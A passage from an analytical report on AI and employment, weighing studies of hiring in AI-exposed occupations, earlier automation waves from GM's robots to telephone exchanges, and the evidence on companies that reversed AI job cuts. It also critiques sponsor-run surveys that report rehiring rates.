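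The disagreement with Stanford is probably mainly because the studies measure different things. A graduate who hoped to be a junior programmer and works in a café is missing from an exposed occupation but is not unemployed. The samples also differ. Stanford's ADP sample has few very small firms and a larger share of workers in exposed occupations than the country as a whole, and the Stanford team found a smaller gap in national surveys. Those surveys cover the whole country but include few people aged 22 to 25 in any one occupation, so they can miss a moderate effect.

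Studies also disagree about pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 for the investment firm Apollo, again using data on how people use Claude. They found that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. The Stanford team found changes in employment but little change in base pay. Edlich and Slok call their estimate causal, but the largest fall, 24.3%, is among service workers, who are not an obvious group for chatbots to affect first. Low-paid workers had unusually fast pay rises after the pandemic, and the end of those rises could look like an effect of AI. The result is a reason to watch wages, but weak evidence that firms are taking the gains from AI through pay.

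There is fairly good evidence that hiring of young people into occupations exposed to AI has slowed, but so far no evidence of a general fall in employment. A finding of no effect does not rule out real losses.

### Performance or belief

None of these studies can show whether firms hired fewer people because AI was doing the work or because managers expected it to. An occupation's exposure score is the same in every firm, whether the firm has a working system, a plan to buy one or no interest in AI. The video experiment showed that managers can become less willing to hire just from hearing about displacement. Even the Stanford finding about how people use Claude can't separate these explanations, because managers can also see which tasks people hand over to AI and may freeze hiring for those jobs first.

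Comparing firms would help more. In an invented example, three groups of call centres each start with an average of 100 agents, and their staffing followed the same trend in earlier years.

| Group | Agents before | Agents a year later | Change compared with firms without AI plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system resolving live calls | 100 | 70 | −25 |
| AI system expected, none in use | 100 | 85 | −10 |
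| No system and no plans | 100 | 95 | |

The fall of 5 in the last group would have happened anyway. The extra fall of 10 in the middle group can't be the result of measured performance, since those firms have no system. The 25 in the first group is harder to interpret, because their managers may have cut more deeply than the system justifies. The dates of the cuts would help, because managers who cut posts before the system started taking calls were acting on belief, while cuts made once it had proved itself are more likely to be due to performance. Checking again a year later would show how many posts each group had refilled.

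Brynjolfsson and colleagues think it is promising to compare employment at firms that adopt AI with employment at firms that don't, but they list several difficulties, citing work by Chandar and Klein Teeselink. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a struggling firm may buy it to cut costs while a growing firm buys it to keep up with orders. Records of adoption are poor, so a company with twenty chatbot licences can look the same as one that has automated its support desk. Some firms cut jobs before they adopt AI, which distorts the "before" measurement. If call centres with AI win clients from call centres without it, both groups may lose staff, which makes AI's effect on jobs look too small.

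Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* summarises a European Central Bank comparison, which found that firms using AI did not create or destroy significantly more jobs overall than firms that didn't, and that some heavy users were slightly more likely to be hiring. This is evidence against the idea that using AI usually leads directly to smaller staffs. But growing firms have more money for new technology, and the comparison does not separate systems that work from systems that a firm has merely bought. Companies that introduce AI in stages, as the software firm in the customer-support study did, allow a better test, because the teams still waiting for it have the same employer and market as the teams already using it. Researchers would need to track each team's headcount as well as its output.

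### Asking employers by law

For some US layoffs, legally required notices are better records than press announcements. Under the federal WARN Act and similar state laws, larger employers must tell the authorities the site, date and number of workers before a mass layoff. Blake (2026), in *List of companies laying off employees in December*, adds up notices covering more than 4,000 workers for that month. Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream, for example, gave notice to 1,543 workers at two sites in California for December 19 and to 803 in Maryland for December 20. These notices specify when and where the jobs will go, whereas P&G's plan leaves the timing and country unclear. The notices don't cover small layoffs, hiring freezes or people who leave by choice.

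In March 2025, New York began asking employers on its layoff notice form whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the layoffs. Employers that answer yes must name the technology, such as AI or robots. In the first months, none answered yes. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, or companies that readily mention AI to investors may be more careful on an official form, where an answer can bring questions from regulators, unions and lawyers. Either way, New York's results are a reason for caution about the 54,836 cuts that employers publicly blamed on AI in 2025, but they don't prove that the true number is near zero.

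A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies and federal agencies to report regularly to the Labor Department on layoffs due to AI and on positions they left unfilled because of it. Reports of unfilled positions would cover the part of displacement that Challenger and the WARN notices both miss. The data would still depend on employers' own accounts of their motives, and a firm can't easily say how many people it would have hired without AI.

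Answers about facts would be easier to check than answers about reasons. A form could ask when an AI system began doing the departing employees' work, what share of that work it now completes, and how many people still do the rest. An employer with no system in place would have to leave the date blank, which would mark the cut as anticipatory whatever reason the company gave. Researchers could then match the answers to payroll records and compare firms with and without working systems.

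## Learning from earlier waves of automation

Most AI-related job cuts are less than two years old, too recent for anyone to know how many will last. Earlier waves of automation are old enough for their longer-term effects to be visible. Five are worth comparing with AI: General Motors' robots in the 1980s, the re-engineering of offices in the 1990s, Tesla's Model 3 line in 2018, office computers, and the telephone exchanges that replaced human operators. For each, a forecaster can ask who claimed what, what anyone had measured at the time, what firms bought or cut, what happened to staffing, and how long any correction took.

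### General Motors' robots

In the early 1980s, Japanese carmakers were winning American customers with small, reliable cars, and General Motors (GM) had just recorded the second annual loss in its history. Roger Smith, who became chief executive in 1981, blamed labour costs and wanted to replace workers with robots. *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, a case study from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, reports that Smith believed robots could "do anything" and puts the cost of the plan at $40 billion to $45 billion. Lean Blog (2016) gives $90 billion over ten years, which probably includes all of GM's capital spending, since the company's finance chief put the total for cars at $45 billion from 1980 to 1986 and expected another $34.7 billion by 1989.

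GM expanded its plans for robots before it had seen the results. Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* describes a "factory of the future" with 4,000 robots that GM announced in 1982 for Saginaw, Michigan. In 1985, GM's coordinator of robot purchasing expected about 10,000 robots to be installed or on order by the end of the year, and said that GM had raised its earlier forecast of 20,000 robots by 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics*.

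GM's orders made robots look like a proven technology. GM owned half of its main robot supplier, GMF Robotics, and accounted for about 70% of GMF's business in 1984. That year GMF's sales rose from 332 robots to 1,208, an increase that made up about two fifths of the growth in the American market. Rising robot sales therefore partly reflected GM's confidence in robots rather than how well the robots worked.

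The Tuck case study reports that GM's internal studies in 1985 found the Japanese cost advantage unchanged after four years of heavy spending. GM spent $6 billion on new technology and automation in 1983, $9 billion in 1984 and $10 billion in 1985. GM could also compare its other plants with a factory in Fremont, California, that it ran jointly with Toyota. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reports that this factory used relatively little advanced technology and had the best productivity and quality of any GM plant in the country.

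A popular comparison of cars built per employee overstates how far GM lagged Toyota. In 1986 GM built 11.7 cars per employee, Ford built 16.1 and Toyota up to 57.7. But GM made more than two thirds of its own parts, so its employee count includes many people whose counterparts worked for Toyota's suppliers. Better evidence comes from Marvin Lieberman and Rajeev Dhawan of UCLA, who found that productivity in GM's plants, already behind Toyota's, fell further between 1984 and 1991.

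Two of GM's newest and most automated assembly plants employed substantially more people than many older factories. Robert Lutz, who was an executive at several carmakers, explained that GM replaced assembly workers with more expensive technicians and added the cost of the machines. At the Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985, robots meant to paint cars painted each other, and production lines stopped for hours while technicians fixed software. The computers also sent instructions that put parts on the wrong cars, according to an account quoted in IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (1991).

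GM did cut many jobs, but mostly for reasons other than automation. In November 1986 it announced that it would close 11 plants and cut 29,000 jobs, and the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Close 11 Midwest Plants, Cut 29,000 Jobs* gives sluggish sales and foreign competition as the causes. Los Angeles Times (1991) reporting on a later round of cuts cites similar causes, including the loss of 12% of the American market. Helper and Henderson trace GM's decline largely to poor design, inferior quality and low productivity. A forecaster who had matched the robot orders of 1985 with the job cuts of 1986 would have found a strong but false link between automation and job loss.

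The corrections took different lengths of time. By late 1986 GM had dropped a plan to build its next family cars on computer-guided carriers and returned to an ordinary assembly line, because the new system was late and full of faults. The Hamtramck plant manager recalled that simply removing unproven and misapplied technology raised output. Productivity there improved by 65% between 1986 and 1991, though the manager gave most of the credit to employee involvement. The figure comes from a profile of an award winner.

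The robot industry took much longer to meet expectations. GMF had hoped for sales of $500 million by 1990, but after carmakers withdrew $90 million in orders, its sales fell to $103 million in 1987 (Los Angeles Times, 1991), about the same as in 1984. Chicago Fed's *Robots* (1987) blamed the slump on carmakers' trouble with the new machines and on American robots that were often too complex and expensive. Jeff Burnstein, who heads the robot makers' trade association, told LaWell (2017), in *That Was Then*, that robot use did not reach the level expected for the early 1980s until 2005. Smith was wrong about what robots could do for GM in 1985, but factories did come to use many more robots, about two decades later than expected.

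### Tesla's Model 3

*1980s Robots Painting Each Other in the Dark*, a flyingpenguin blog post, points out that Tesla made a similar mistake three decades later in the Fremont plant that GM had shared with Toyota. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised an unusually automated line for the Model 3 and a rate of 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017. Tesla built 2,425 in the entire last quarter of that year.

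Tesla's managers had no evidence from running such a heavily automated line at the volume they planned, because nobody had built one. In April 2018 Musk wrote publicly that excessive automation had been his mistake. Soon afterwards Tesla told shareholders that it had temporarily brought back manual or partly manual work in some steps of the battery and final assembly lines. It also removed a network of conveyors and set up another assembly line in a large tent. It built 5,000 cars in the last week of June 2018.

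Tesla's total workforce grew from about 37,500 at the end of 2017 to about 48,800 a year later. In 2018, it announced that it would cut about 9% of its jobs, mostly salaried ones, but the cuts were meant to reduce costs and had little to do with the robots.

Tesla made the correction in about a year, compared with up to six at GM. It was probably faster because it had one product with a public weekly target, so everyone could see the shortfall, and because it was running short of cash. GM could fund a disappointing programme for years from its other business.

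### Re-engineering in the 1990s

GM and Tesla installed machines that didn't work well enough. In the re-engineering wave, firms cut office staff on the promise that computers and redesigned procedures would let fewer people do the work. The idea came from Michael Hammer, a former computer science professor, and James Champy, a consultant. Hammer's best-known example, in a 1990 *Harvard Business Review* article, was Ford's accounts payable department, which employed more than 500 people in North America. Ford had planned to automate the existing work and cut staff by 20%, until it learned that Mazda, a smaller carmaker, did the same job with five people. Ford then redesigned the process so that a clerk at the loading dock checked each delivery against a database and the computer issued the payment without an invoice, and staff fell by 75%.

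Ford's result was measured, but in only one department. Consultants sold the method to firms with different work, and managers often decided how much to cut before redesigning anything. A 1994 survey by Champy's firm, CSC Index, found that 73% of the companies used re-engineering to eliminate jobs, cutting 21% of jobs on average. Of 99 completed projects, 67% had produced mediocre, marginal or failed results. Hammer and Champy had estimated in their 1993 book *Reengineering the Corporation* that 50% to 70% of attempts fell short of the dramatic results their sponsors wanted, though they called the figure unscientific.

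These failure rates are easy to misuse in a forecast of reversals, because the surveys recorded managers' disappointment and did not track whether firms refilled the posts. A firm can cut a fifth of its staff, be disappointed with the savings and never rehire.

The founders of re-engineering changed their minds in about five years. In 1995 Thomas Davenport, an early advocate, published an article calling it the fad that forgot people, and Hammer admitted the following year that he had paid too little attention to the human side. Davenport also co-wrote the survey that found firms cutting staff because of AI's potential. His experience with re-engineering probably helps explain his advice to wait for measured results, though it may also incline him to see the same mistakes in AI.

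### Office computers and Solow's paradox

The re-engineers were partly right, since office computers eventually benefited firms that changed how they worked. For many years, though, national productivity figures showed no gain from computers. In a July 1987 book review, quoted in Baslandze and colleagues' paper on finance executives, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as Solow's productivity paradox. American firms had been buying computers for more than two decades, yet output per hour had grown by only about 1.5% a year since 1973, roughly half the rate of the preceding 25 years.

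Economists offered several explanations for the slow growth in productivity. Computers were still a small part of firms' equipment, official statistics missed improvements in quality, and many firms had bought machines without changing how people worked. In the mid-1990s growth in output per hour rose to nearly 3% a year and stayed there for about a decade. Baslandze and colleagues cite estimates that roughly equal parts of the improvement came from greater investment in information technology and from general gains in efficiency. Growth then slowed again. People who expected computers to raise productivity were largely right about the size of the gain, but wrong about how soon it would come and how long it would last.

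The *productivity J-curve* is one explanation for the delay. To benefit from a broadly useful technology, firms have to redesign procedures, retrain staff and write software. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) points out that national accounts measure much of this investment poorly. Firms use labour to produce valuable assets that don't count as output, so measured productivity is too low at first. When the investment pays off, measured productivity growth is too high, because the figures include the extra output but not the earlier investment that produced it.

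Suppose the 100 employees of a call centre answer 1,000 calls a month each. The firm buys a new records system and takes 10 employees off the phones for a year to rewrite procedures and train the rest. The remaining 90 still answer 1,000 calls each, so the average over all 100 falls to 900. When the work is finished, the 10 return to the phones and all 100 employees answer 1,250 calls a month each.

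| Period | Calls answered per month | Calls per employee | Change from the previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new system | 100,000 | 1,000 | |
| During the reorganisation | 90,000 | 900 | −10% |
| After the reorganisation | 125,000 | 1,250 | +39% |

The true improvement from start to finish is 25%. Anyone who looked only at the second period would conclude that the system had failed, and anyone who looked only at the third would think it had been an even greater success than it was. Plotted over time, the figures dip and then climb well above their starting point, which gives the curve its name. (The example assumes that the firm has enough callers to keep everyone busy.)

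The uncounted investment appears to be large. After allowing for work connected with computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculate that *total factor productivity* (output relative to the labour and capital that produced it) was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures show. In a 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004 and found that AI's effect on the figures was small but growing.

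The J-curve suggests that AI spending that hasn't paid off yet may still do so, but it doesn't predict which spending will. GM's results in 1985 would also have fitted the first half of a J. Its Hamtramck plant improved because GM removed machines and listened to assembly workers, and waiting longer would probably not have achieved the same. A dip supports the J-curve explanation only if the firm is doing the reorganising that the theory says causes the dip. An executive who can't name any procedures that changed has little reason to expect an upswing.

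The J-curve also matters for the timing of job cuts. During the dip, a firm needs its existing staff to keep the business running and extra labour to reorganise it. A call centre that dismissed 30 agents when it bought the system would have lost some of the people who could redesign the work. If AI follows the same path, the largest effects on headcount should come after the reorganisation, and earlier cuts would be more likely to fail.

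AI may not follow exactly the same path as office computers. Baslandze and colleagues found that the typical firm rents AI through subscriptions and spends little on equipment. Extra capital per worker accounts for about 15% of the productivity growth that firms' finance executives attribute to AI, a much smaller share than in the 1990s. Renting should make the initial dip in productivity cheaper and shorter, but firms will still need to reorganise, which was the slow part with office computers.

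### Telephone exchanges

Until the 1920s, most American callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected the call by plugging a cord into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this. Small independent telephone companies adopted it first. AT&T, the dominant company, waited, and its records show years of testing. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes this testing in detail.

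AT&T's pilot tests of automatic telephone switches in the early 1900s found no real savings and no better service than operators gave. In 1904 its engineers observed Strowger machines, an early type of automatic switch, that other companies had installed in five cities. From 1907 AT&T ran laboratory tests, field studies and cost comparisons almost continuously. The machines took another ten years to match operators on speed and errors. AT&T's engineers did not recommend them until 1917, and then only for large cities with several exchanges, where they expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators.

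The outcome was close to the forecast. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares smaller cities before and after the switch to dialling. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately, and the jobs did not come back. The forecast covered operators of all ages in large cities, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Exchanges kept some operators for long-distance calls, emergencies and information, and these operators tended to be older and more experienced.

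AT&T could make much of this reduction without dismissing operators. An earlier draft by Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) reports that preparing an exchange took two to three years and that as many as 40% of operators left each year. If an exchange with 100 operators lost 40% a year and replaced nobody, 36 would remain after two years and 22 after three. In practice, AT&T hired temporary operators to keep the switchboards running until the changeover, which took a few minutes.

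AT&T was slow to replace operators with mechanical switches, even after the switches worked. Dial service covered 32% of its telephones in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and the last exchange changed over in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay partly to the other work that depended on the operator. She timed calls for billing and helped people who didn't know a number. Customers also identified exchanges by name, so before they could dial one, AT&T had to put letters beside the numbers on the dial, print new directories and teach the public to use them. Cost was the other reason. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of customers, so mechanical switches saved a great deal in big cities but little in small ones.

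Historians disagree about why AT&T finally switched to dialling. Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, thinks rising wages after the First World War were probably the most important factor. Feigenbaum and Gross found no relation between a city's employment rate and its switch to dialling, and they put more weight on the growing complexity of big-city networks. Their employment data are a rough proxy for wage pressure, so both factors could have mattered.

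By 1950, machines had reduced the number of telephone operators in hundreds of cities, but national totals did not show the loss. Price reports that the national number rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to about 342,000 around 1950, because Americans made far more calls, and then fell to 40,000 by 1984. In 2019 the telecommunications industry employed 1,460 operators.

Women who were already operators when the machines arrived were less likely to have a job ten years later than similar women in cities without the machines, and those who did work were more often in lower-paid occupations. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards were as likely to be employed as young women had been before, because jobs for typists, secretaries and restaurant staff grew. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression. The recent shortfall of young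 workers in AI-exposed occupations could likewise coexist with growth in other jobs.

### What separated the lasting changes from the reversed ones

| Case | Claim | What anyone had measured | What firms bought or cut | Staffing | Time to correct or confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM's robots | Chief executive: robots would solve GM's labour-cost problem | By 1985, no narrowing of the cost gap with Japan | Thousands of robots, within a plan of $40–45 billion | Newest plants employed more people than many older ones; other plants closed as sales fell | One to six years at GM; about 20 years for robot use to reach early expectations |
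| Re-engineering | Consultants: redesigned offices could run with far fewer people | Strong results at a few firms, such as Ford | 21% of jobs on average at firms that used it to cut | Large cuts; surveys did not count refilled posts | About five years until leading advocates changed their minds |
| Tesla's Model 3 | Chief executive: a highly automated line would reach 5,000 cars a week in 2017 | Nothing at that volume | Robots and conveyors, some soon removed | Total workforce grew by 30% in 2018 | About a year |
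| Office computers | Makers and managers: computers would raise productivity | No gain visible in national figures by 1987 | Hardware, software and years of reorganisation | Early losses mainly in routine clerical work | About eight years after Solow's remark |
| Telephone exchanges | AT&T's engineers: 70–80% fewer operators in large cities | More than ten years of tests | Dial equipment, one exchange at a time | Young operators fell by 50–80% in each city and did not return | No reversal; the roll-out took 59 years |

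Advance testing is the obvious difference between AT&T and GM, but it doesn't explain the outcomes in all five cases. Firms bought office computers for years without good evidence that they were worth the money, and kept them. Willingness to reorganise doesn't explain the outcomes either, because re-engineering was almost entirely reorganisation.

The order of events distinguishes the cases better. AT&T converted one exchange at a time, and the number of operators fell when machines took over their calls. Offices adopted computers gradually, and staffing adjusted as the work changed. GM ordered robots by the thousand before it had a plant where they worked well, Tesla designed a whole line around automation it had never run, and many re-engineering firms chose a number of jobs to cut before redesigning the work. In the last three cases, firms made a large commitment before learning whether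 it was justified.

Haste may be a result of other problems. AT&T was a regulated monopoly with no rivals, while GM was losing customers to Japanese carmakers and Tesla was short of money. Firms in trouble tend to gamble, and they might have done badly with any strategy. Five cases cannot show whether moving slowly causes success or whether success allows firms to move slowly.

The invented call centre partly fits both patterns. The 40 posts that its AI system can replace could disappear as the operators' jobs did, while the other 30 cuts were based on an untested claim, like GM's use of robots. A forecaster who labels the whole firm a success or a failure will therefore get the number of jobs wrong.

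### Why the table gives no base rate

In three of the five cases, firms or their advisers backed away from their promises. This does not mean that 60% of AI job cuts will be reversed.

The three cases measure different things. GM and Tesla removed machines and needed more workers than planned, but the evidence does not show that they rehired people whom robots had replaced. Re-engineering firms did dismiss people, but there is no count of how many posts they refilled. None of these cases directly measures the kind of reversal an AI forecast needs.

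Failures are also more likely to become famous, because a story about robots painting each other is more interesting than one about a machine that works. Suppose firms carry out 1,000 automation projects and 200 of them fail. If journalists and business schools write about 5% of the failures and 0.5% of the successes, they will produce 10 accounts of failure and 4 of success. A reader relying on these accounts would put the failure rate at 71%, when it is actually 20%. Feigenbaum and Gross mention some quiet successes, such as automatic washing machines, which replaced laundry workers without many other changes, but these seldom appear in lists of lessons for managers.

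A forecaster could learn very little from five projects, even if they were chosen at random. If three of the five had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

AI is also easier to upgrade than earlier machines were. A robot that GM bought in 1985 could do roughly the same work five years later, and getting a better one meant buying it, at about $70,000 for a typical welding robot. A firm that subscribes to an AI service can often switch to a stronger model within weeks of its release. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system's score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Some AI systems that fall short today will therefore be good enough before firms finish rehiring, which would make reversals rarer than with machines that don't improve.

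Better models may do little to shorten the kinds of delays that slowed the automation of telephone exchanges. AT&T's machines matched its operators by about 1917, but the last exchange was not automated until 61 years later. Much of the delay came from adapting the systems around the operators and from towns too small to justify the cost. Cost is less of a barrier for small firms adopting AI because subscriptions are cheap, but they still have to adapt their systems. A model that answers a customer's question perfectly cannot issue a refund until somebody connects it to the payment system and decides who is responsible for mistakes.

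Cheap subscriptions could also make mistakes easier to undo. GM had billions of dollars tied up in equipment, but an employer that regrets an AI deployment can cancel the service and advertise the jobs within weeks. Klarna and other firms have already returned work to people, and such reversals may come sooner after the cuts than the five historical cases suggest. However, the dismissed staff may no longer be available, and the jobs may go to other people on different terms.

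## Estimating how many AI job cuts are reversed

Articles about employers that regret replacing people with AI tend to name the same few companies, including Klarna, Ford, IBM and Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Of these four, only Commonwealth Bank clearly reversed the AI job cuts it had announced, which numbered 45. The other three cases are harder to classify. Surveys that try to count reversals across many employers have headline figures ranging from 19% to 68%.

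### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank, Ford and IBM

Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) reports that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shrank from 5,500 to 3,400 employees while declaring that AI could do people's jobs. Much of that drop came from a hiring freeze that began in 2023, not from layoffs. Klarna's chatbot also took over enquiries that outside contractors had handled, so some of the lost jobs were never in Klarna's headcount.

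In 2025 Klarna began recruiting human agents again, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on its chatbot. Klarna appears to have hired few agents. *‘AI rebounding’* (Joshua Hong, 2026) quotes a Klarna spokesperson who described hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people for complex and sensitive cases. Forkast reports that Klarna disputes the word "reversal", because AI still does the work of more than 800 roles and the new agents are part of a premium support pilot. Klarna has an interest in presenting its AI as a success, but hiring even 40 agents would have refilled only 5% of those 800 roles.

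Commonwealth Bank announced in 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice system was taking some of its calls. The staff union objected that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. Within weeks the bank withdrew the cuts and called them an "error", according to Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026). This full reversal was unusually easy to see because the union contested the decision in public while the staff were still employed.

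Accounts differ on whether Ford had laid off the engineers it brought in. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, writes that Ford let go of the veteran engineers who used to check quality and put 350 of them back in June 2026. Bussewitz reports only that Ford had "hired or promoted" 350 engineers. According to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), Ford did this over the previous three years, and many of the engineers were former employees. The engineers Ford promoted had not lost their jobs, and the former employees may have retired or left by choice. None of these accounts gives the size or date of an AI layoff that the 350 would reverse.

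Ford's mistake is clearer. Charles Poon, a vice president, said the company had wrongly expected AI to produce high-quality products once it had the design requirements. The experienced engineers now look for likely failures before a part reaches the factory. Ford's chief executive says falling warranty and recall costs have saved hundreds of millions of dollars, and in 2026 the company came first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's study of new-car quality. Ford says AI also contributed to the improvement. The case is good evidence that the engineers were worth paying for, but it should not count as 350 reversed layoffs, because Ford was correcting its over-reliance on automated checks.

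The reported number of job cuts at IBM is doubtful. Information Age reports that IBM cut 8,000 workers in 2023 to implement automation and later rehired some of them. The figure probably began as a forecast. In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that AI could replace about 30% of the company's 26,000 back-office jobs, or 7,800, within five years. Two years later he said that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources staff, while IBM's total employment had grown.

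Illingworth reports that IBM's HR system now answers 94% of queries and that the company is tripling its graduate hiring. Forkast describes the hiring as a redesign of junior jobs, and the recruits are not replacing the HR staff. IBM may need more people because of AI, but for other work.

| Company | Work cut or handed to AI | What went wrong | What came back | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
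| Klarna | Customer service equal to 800 or more roles, partly at contractors | Service suffered from too much reliance on the chatbot | A small number of skilled agents | Small partial reversal |
| Commonwealth Bank | 45 customer service jobs | The bank misjudged how many staff it needed | All 45 jobs | Full reversal within weeks |
| Ford | Quality checks, with no documented AI layoff | Automated checks did not perform as expected | About 350 engineers hired, promoted or brought back | Correction of over-reliance |
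| IBM | A couple of hundred HR roles | No reported failure | More graduate hiring in redesigned jobs | Not a reversal |

None of these accounts gives the pay of the people who came back. Commonwealth Bank's staff presumably kept their old terms, since they kept their old jobs. Klarna's new agents and Ford's engineers may earn more or less than the people who did the work before.

The well-known reversals are a biased sample, as they were in earlier waves of automation. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which sells staff assessment tests, told Bussewitz that firms don't always publicise reversals, because their shareholders may have liked the original cuts.

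### What employers report

Careerminds surveyed 600 HR professionals whose organisations had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. More than three in four said their organisation had laid people off because of technological advances such as AI. Of the companies with AI-led layoffs, 68.3% had refilled at least a quarter of the posts, including 35.6% that had refilled more than half.

These answers give only a rough idea of how many posts came back. If every firm cut the same number, and the remaining 31.7% of firms refilled between none and a quarter of their cut posts, then the share of all posts that came back is between 26% and 60%. The low figure takes the smallest share that each firm's answer allows (0.327 × 25% + 0.356 × 50%), and the high figure takes the largest. The middle of each band gives about 43%.

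Even 26% may be too high. Yotzov and colleagues' survey from the same winter suggests that firms with AI layoffs were much rarer than in Careerminds' sample. In the Careerminds survey, 2.1% of respondents also said they had waited more than a year to refill posts, although the layoffs were supposed to have happened within the past 12 months. Some respondents must have had older layoffs in mind or answered carelessly. According to Innovative Human Capital, the survey ran from February 12 to 14, 2026, so respondents had little time to check company records.

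Careerminds, which sells outplacement (help for dismissed staff) and a tool for planning workforce changes, presents its survey results in the way that best suits its business. It says in one heading that 75% of organisations found AI redundancies cost more than they saved, but its own figures show that 30.9% lost money and 42.4% broke even. HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* adds another error by reporting that two in three employers were rehiring laid-off staff. The survey counted refilled roles, whoever filled them.

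For *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), Orgvue, which sells software for planning organisations, surveyed 1,000 senior leaders at medium and large organisations. Of these, 39% had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of that group, or about 21% of all the leaders, admitted wrong decisions about those redundancies. These figures measure regret and do not show how many employers rehired.

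The rehiring figure comes from a smaller survey in September 2025, which covered 300 HR managers in the United States, according to Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce*. HRTechCube's *New Research Highlights Complexity of Deploying AI in Workforce* reports that 32% of the organisations that made redundancies on the promise of AI savings had to rehire staff. If 39% of the organisations surveyed had made such redundancies, as in the earlier survey, the result would rest on about 117 answers, and sampling error alone would put the true figure anywhere from 24% to 40%. The figure also counts organisations rather than jobs, so one that cut 200 posts and refilled two would count as much as one that refilled all 200.

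Robert Half, a recruitment firm, found almost the same percentage. Joshua Hong reports from its July 2026 survey that 32% of US hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI later reinstated the same or similar roles. Robert Half's own website gives the figure as "3 in 10 employers", without saying that it covers only employers that had cut posts because of AI. Taken literally, that version would imply that AI had led to job cuts at 30% or more of all employers.

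In Canada the figure was 34%, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. The survey reached 1,365 hiring managers, but the 34% applies only to those who had eliminated positions after implementing AI. Some of those cuts could have had nothing to do with AI.

Among the US managers in Robert Half's survey who had reinstated roles, 40% said the positions needed knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, and 38% said they needed more human oversight than expected. But 39% cited increased business demand. If the invented call centre wins a new client and hires ten agents to serve it, it may refill posts it had cut because of AI even though the system works as planned. A headcount forecast should include such hires because they bring jobs back, but they are not evidence that managers overestimated AI.

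### SHL's 19%

In June and July 2026 SHL commissioned an online survey, which SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes as covering 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom. In the US, 19.1% said an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return, compared with 13% in the UK. The combined figure was 16%, about 326 people, and among workers aged 18 to 24 it was 24%.

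According to the headline of Joshua Hong's article, nearly 20% of U.S. workers replaced by AI were invited to return, but the article itself gives the figure as 19.1% of all American respondents. The headline's version is believable and would be useful as a reversal rate. The article's version would mean that about one in five American workers both lost a job to AI and were invited back.

SHL's own numbers support the second version. Its figure of 326 people is 16% of the entire sample of 2,036, so the percentage cannot refer only to workers whom AI had replaced.

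Read that way, the result is not credible. Applied to all employed Americans, 19.1% would be roughly 30 million people. That is more than 140 times all the US job cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023. It is also four times the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of displaced workers from 2023 to 2025, which is not limited to AI. In the YouGov survey of American workers, only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI.

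Unannounced layoffs cannot explain a gap of this size, so many of SHL's respondents must have meant something else. Some may have kept their jobs but counted having part of their work given to AI and then returned to them. Others may have misread the question or clicked through it, a known problem with online panels. The survey's stated margin of error, about five percentage points, doesn't cover these mistakes.

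Sources use different definitions of "AI rebounding", SHL's term. Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026) describes it as going back to the same job, while SmarterArticles points out that the survey recorded invitations to return. Only 8% of the 326 people said they would refuse under any circumstances, but that is about 26 people, and people may respond differently to an actual offer. Half wanted a substantial pay rise. A forecaster can use these answers as weak evidence that returning staff would cost more, but should not use the 19% as a reversal rate.

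### Why the surveys conflict

| Survey | Who answered | Result | What it is a share of | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careerminds | 600 HR professionals | 68% refilled a quarter or more of the posts | Firms with AI-led layoffs | Outplacement and workforce planning |
| Orgvue | 300 US managers in HR | 32% rehired staff | Firms that cut jobs expecting AI savings | Workforce-planning software |
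| Robert Half | US hiring managers | 32% reinstated the same or similar roles | Managers whose organisations cut posts because of AI | Recruitment |
| SHL | 2,036 US and UK workers | 19% in the US, 13% in the UK | All respondents | Staff assessment |

All four sponsors would benefit if employers believed that cutting staff without expert help was a mistake. Each sponsor chooses the question, the sample and the headline, so its results can favor that view without any fabrication. The surveys also measure different things, which is a more important problem.

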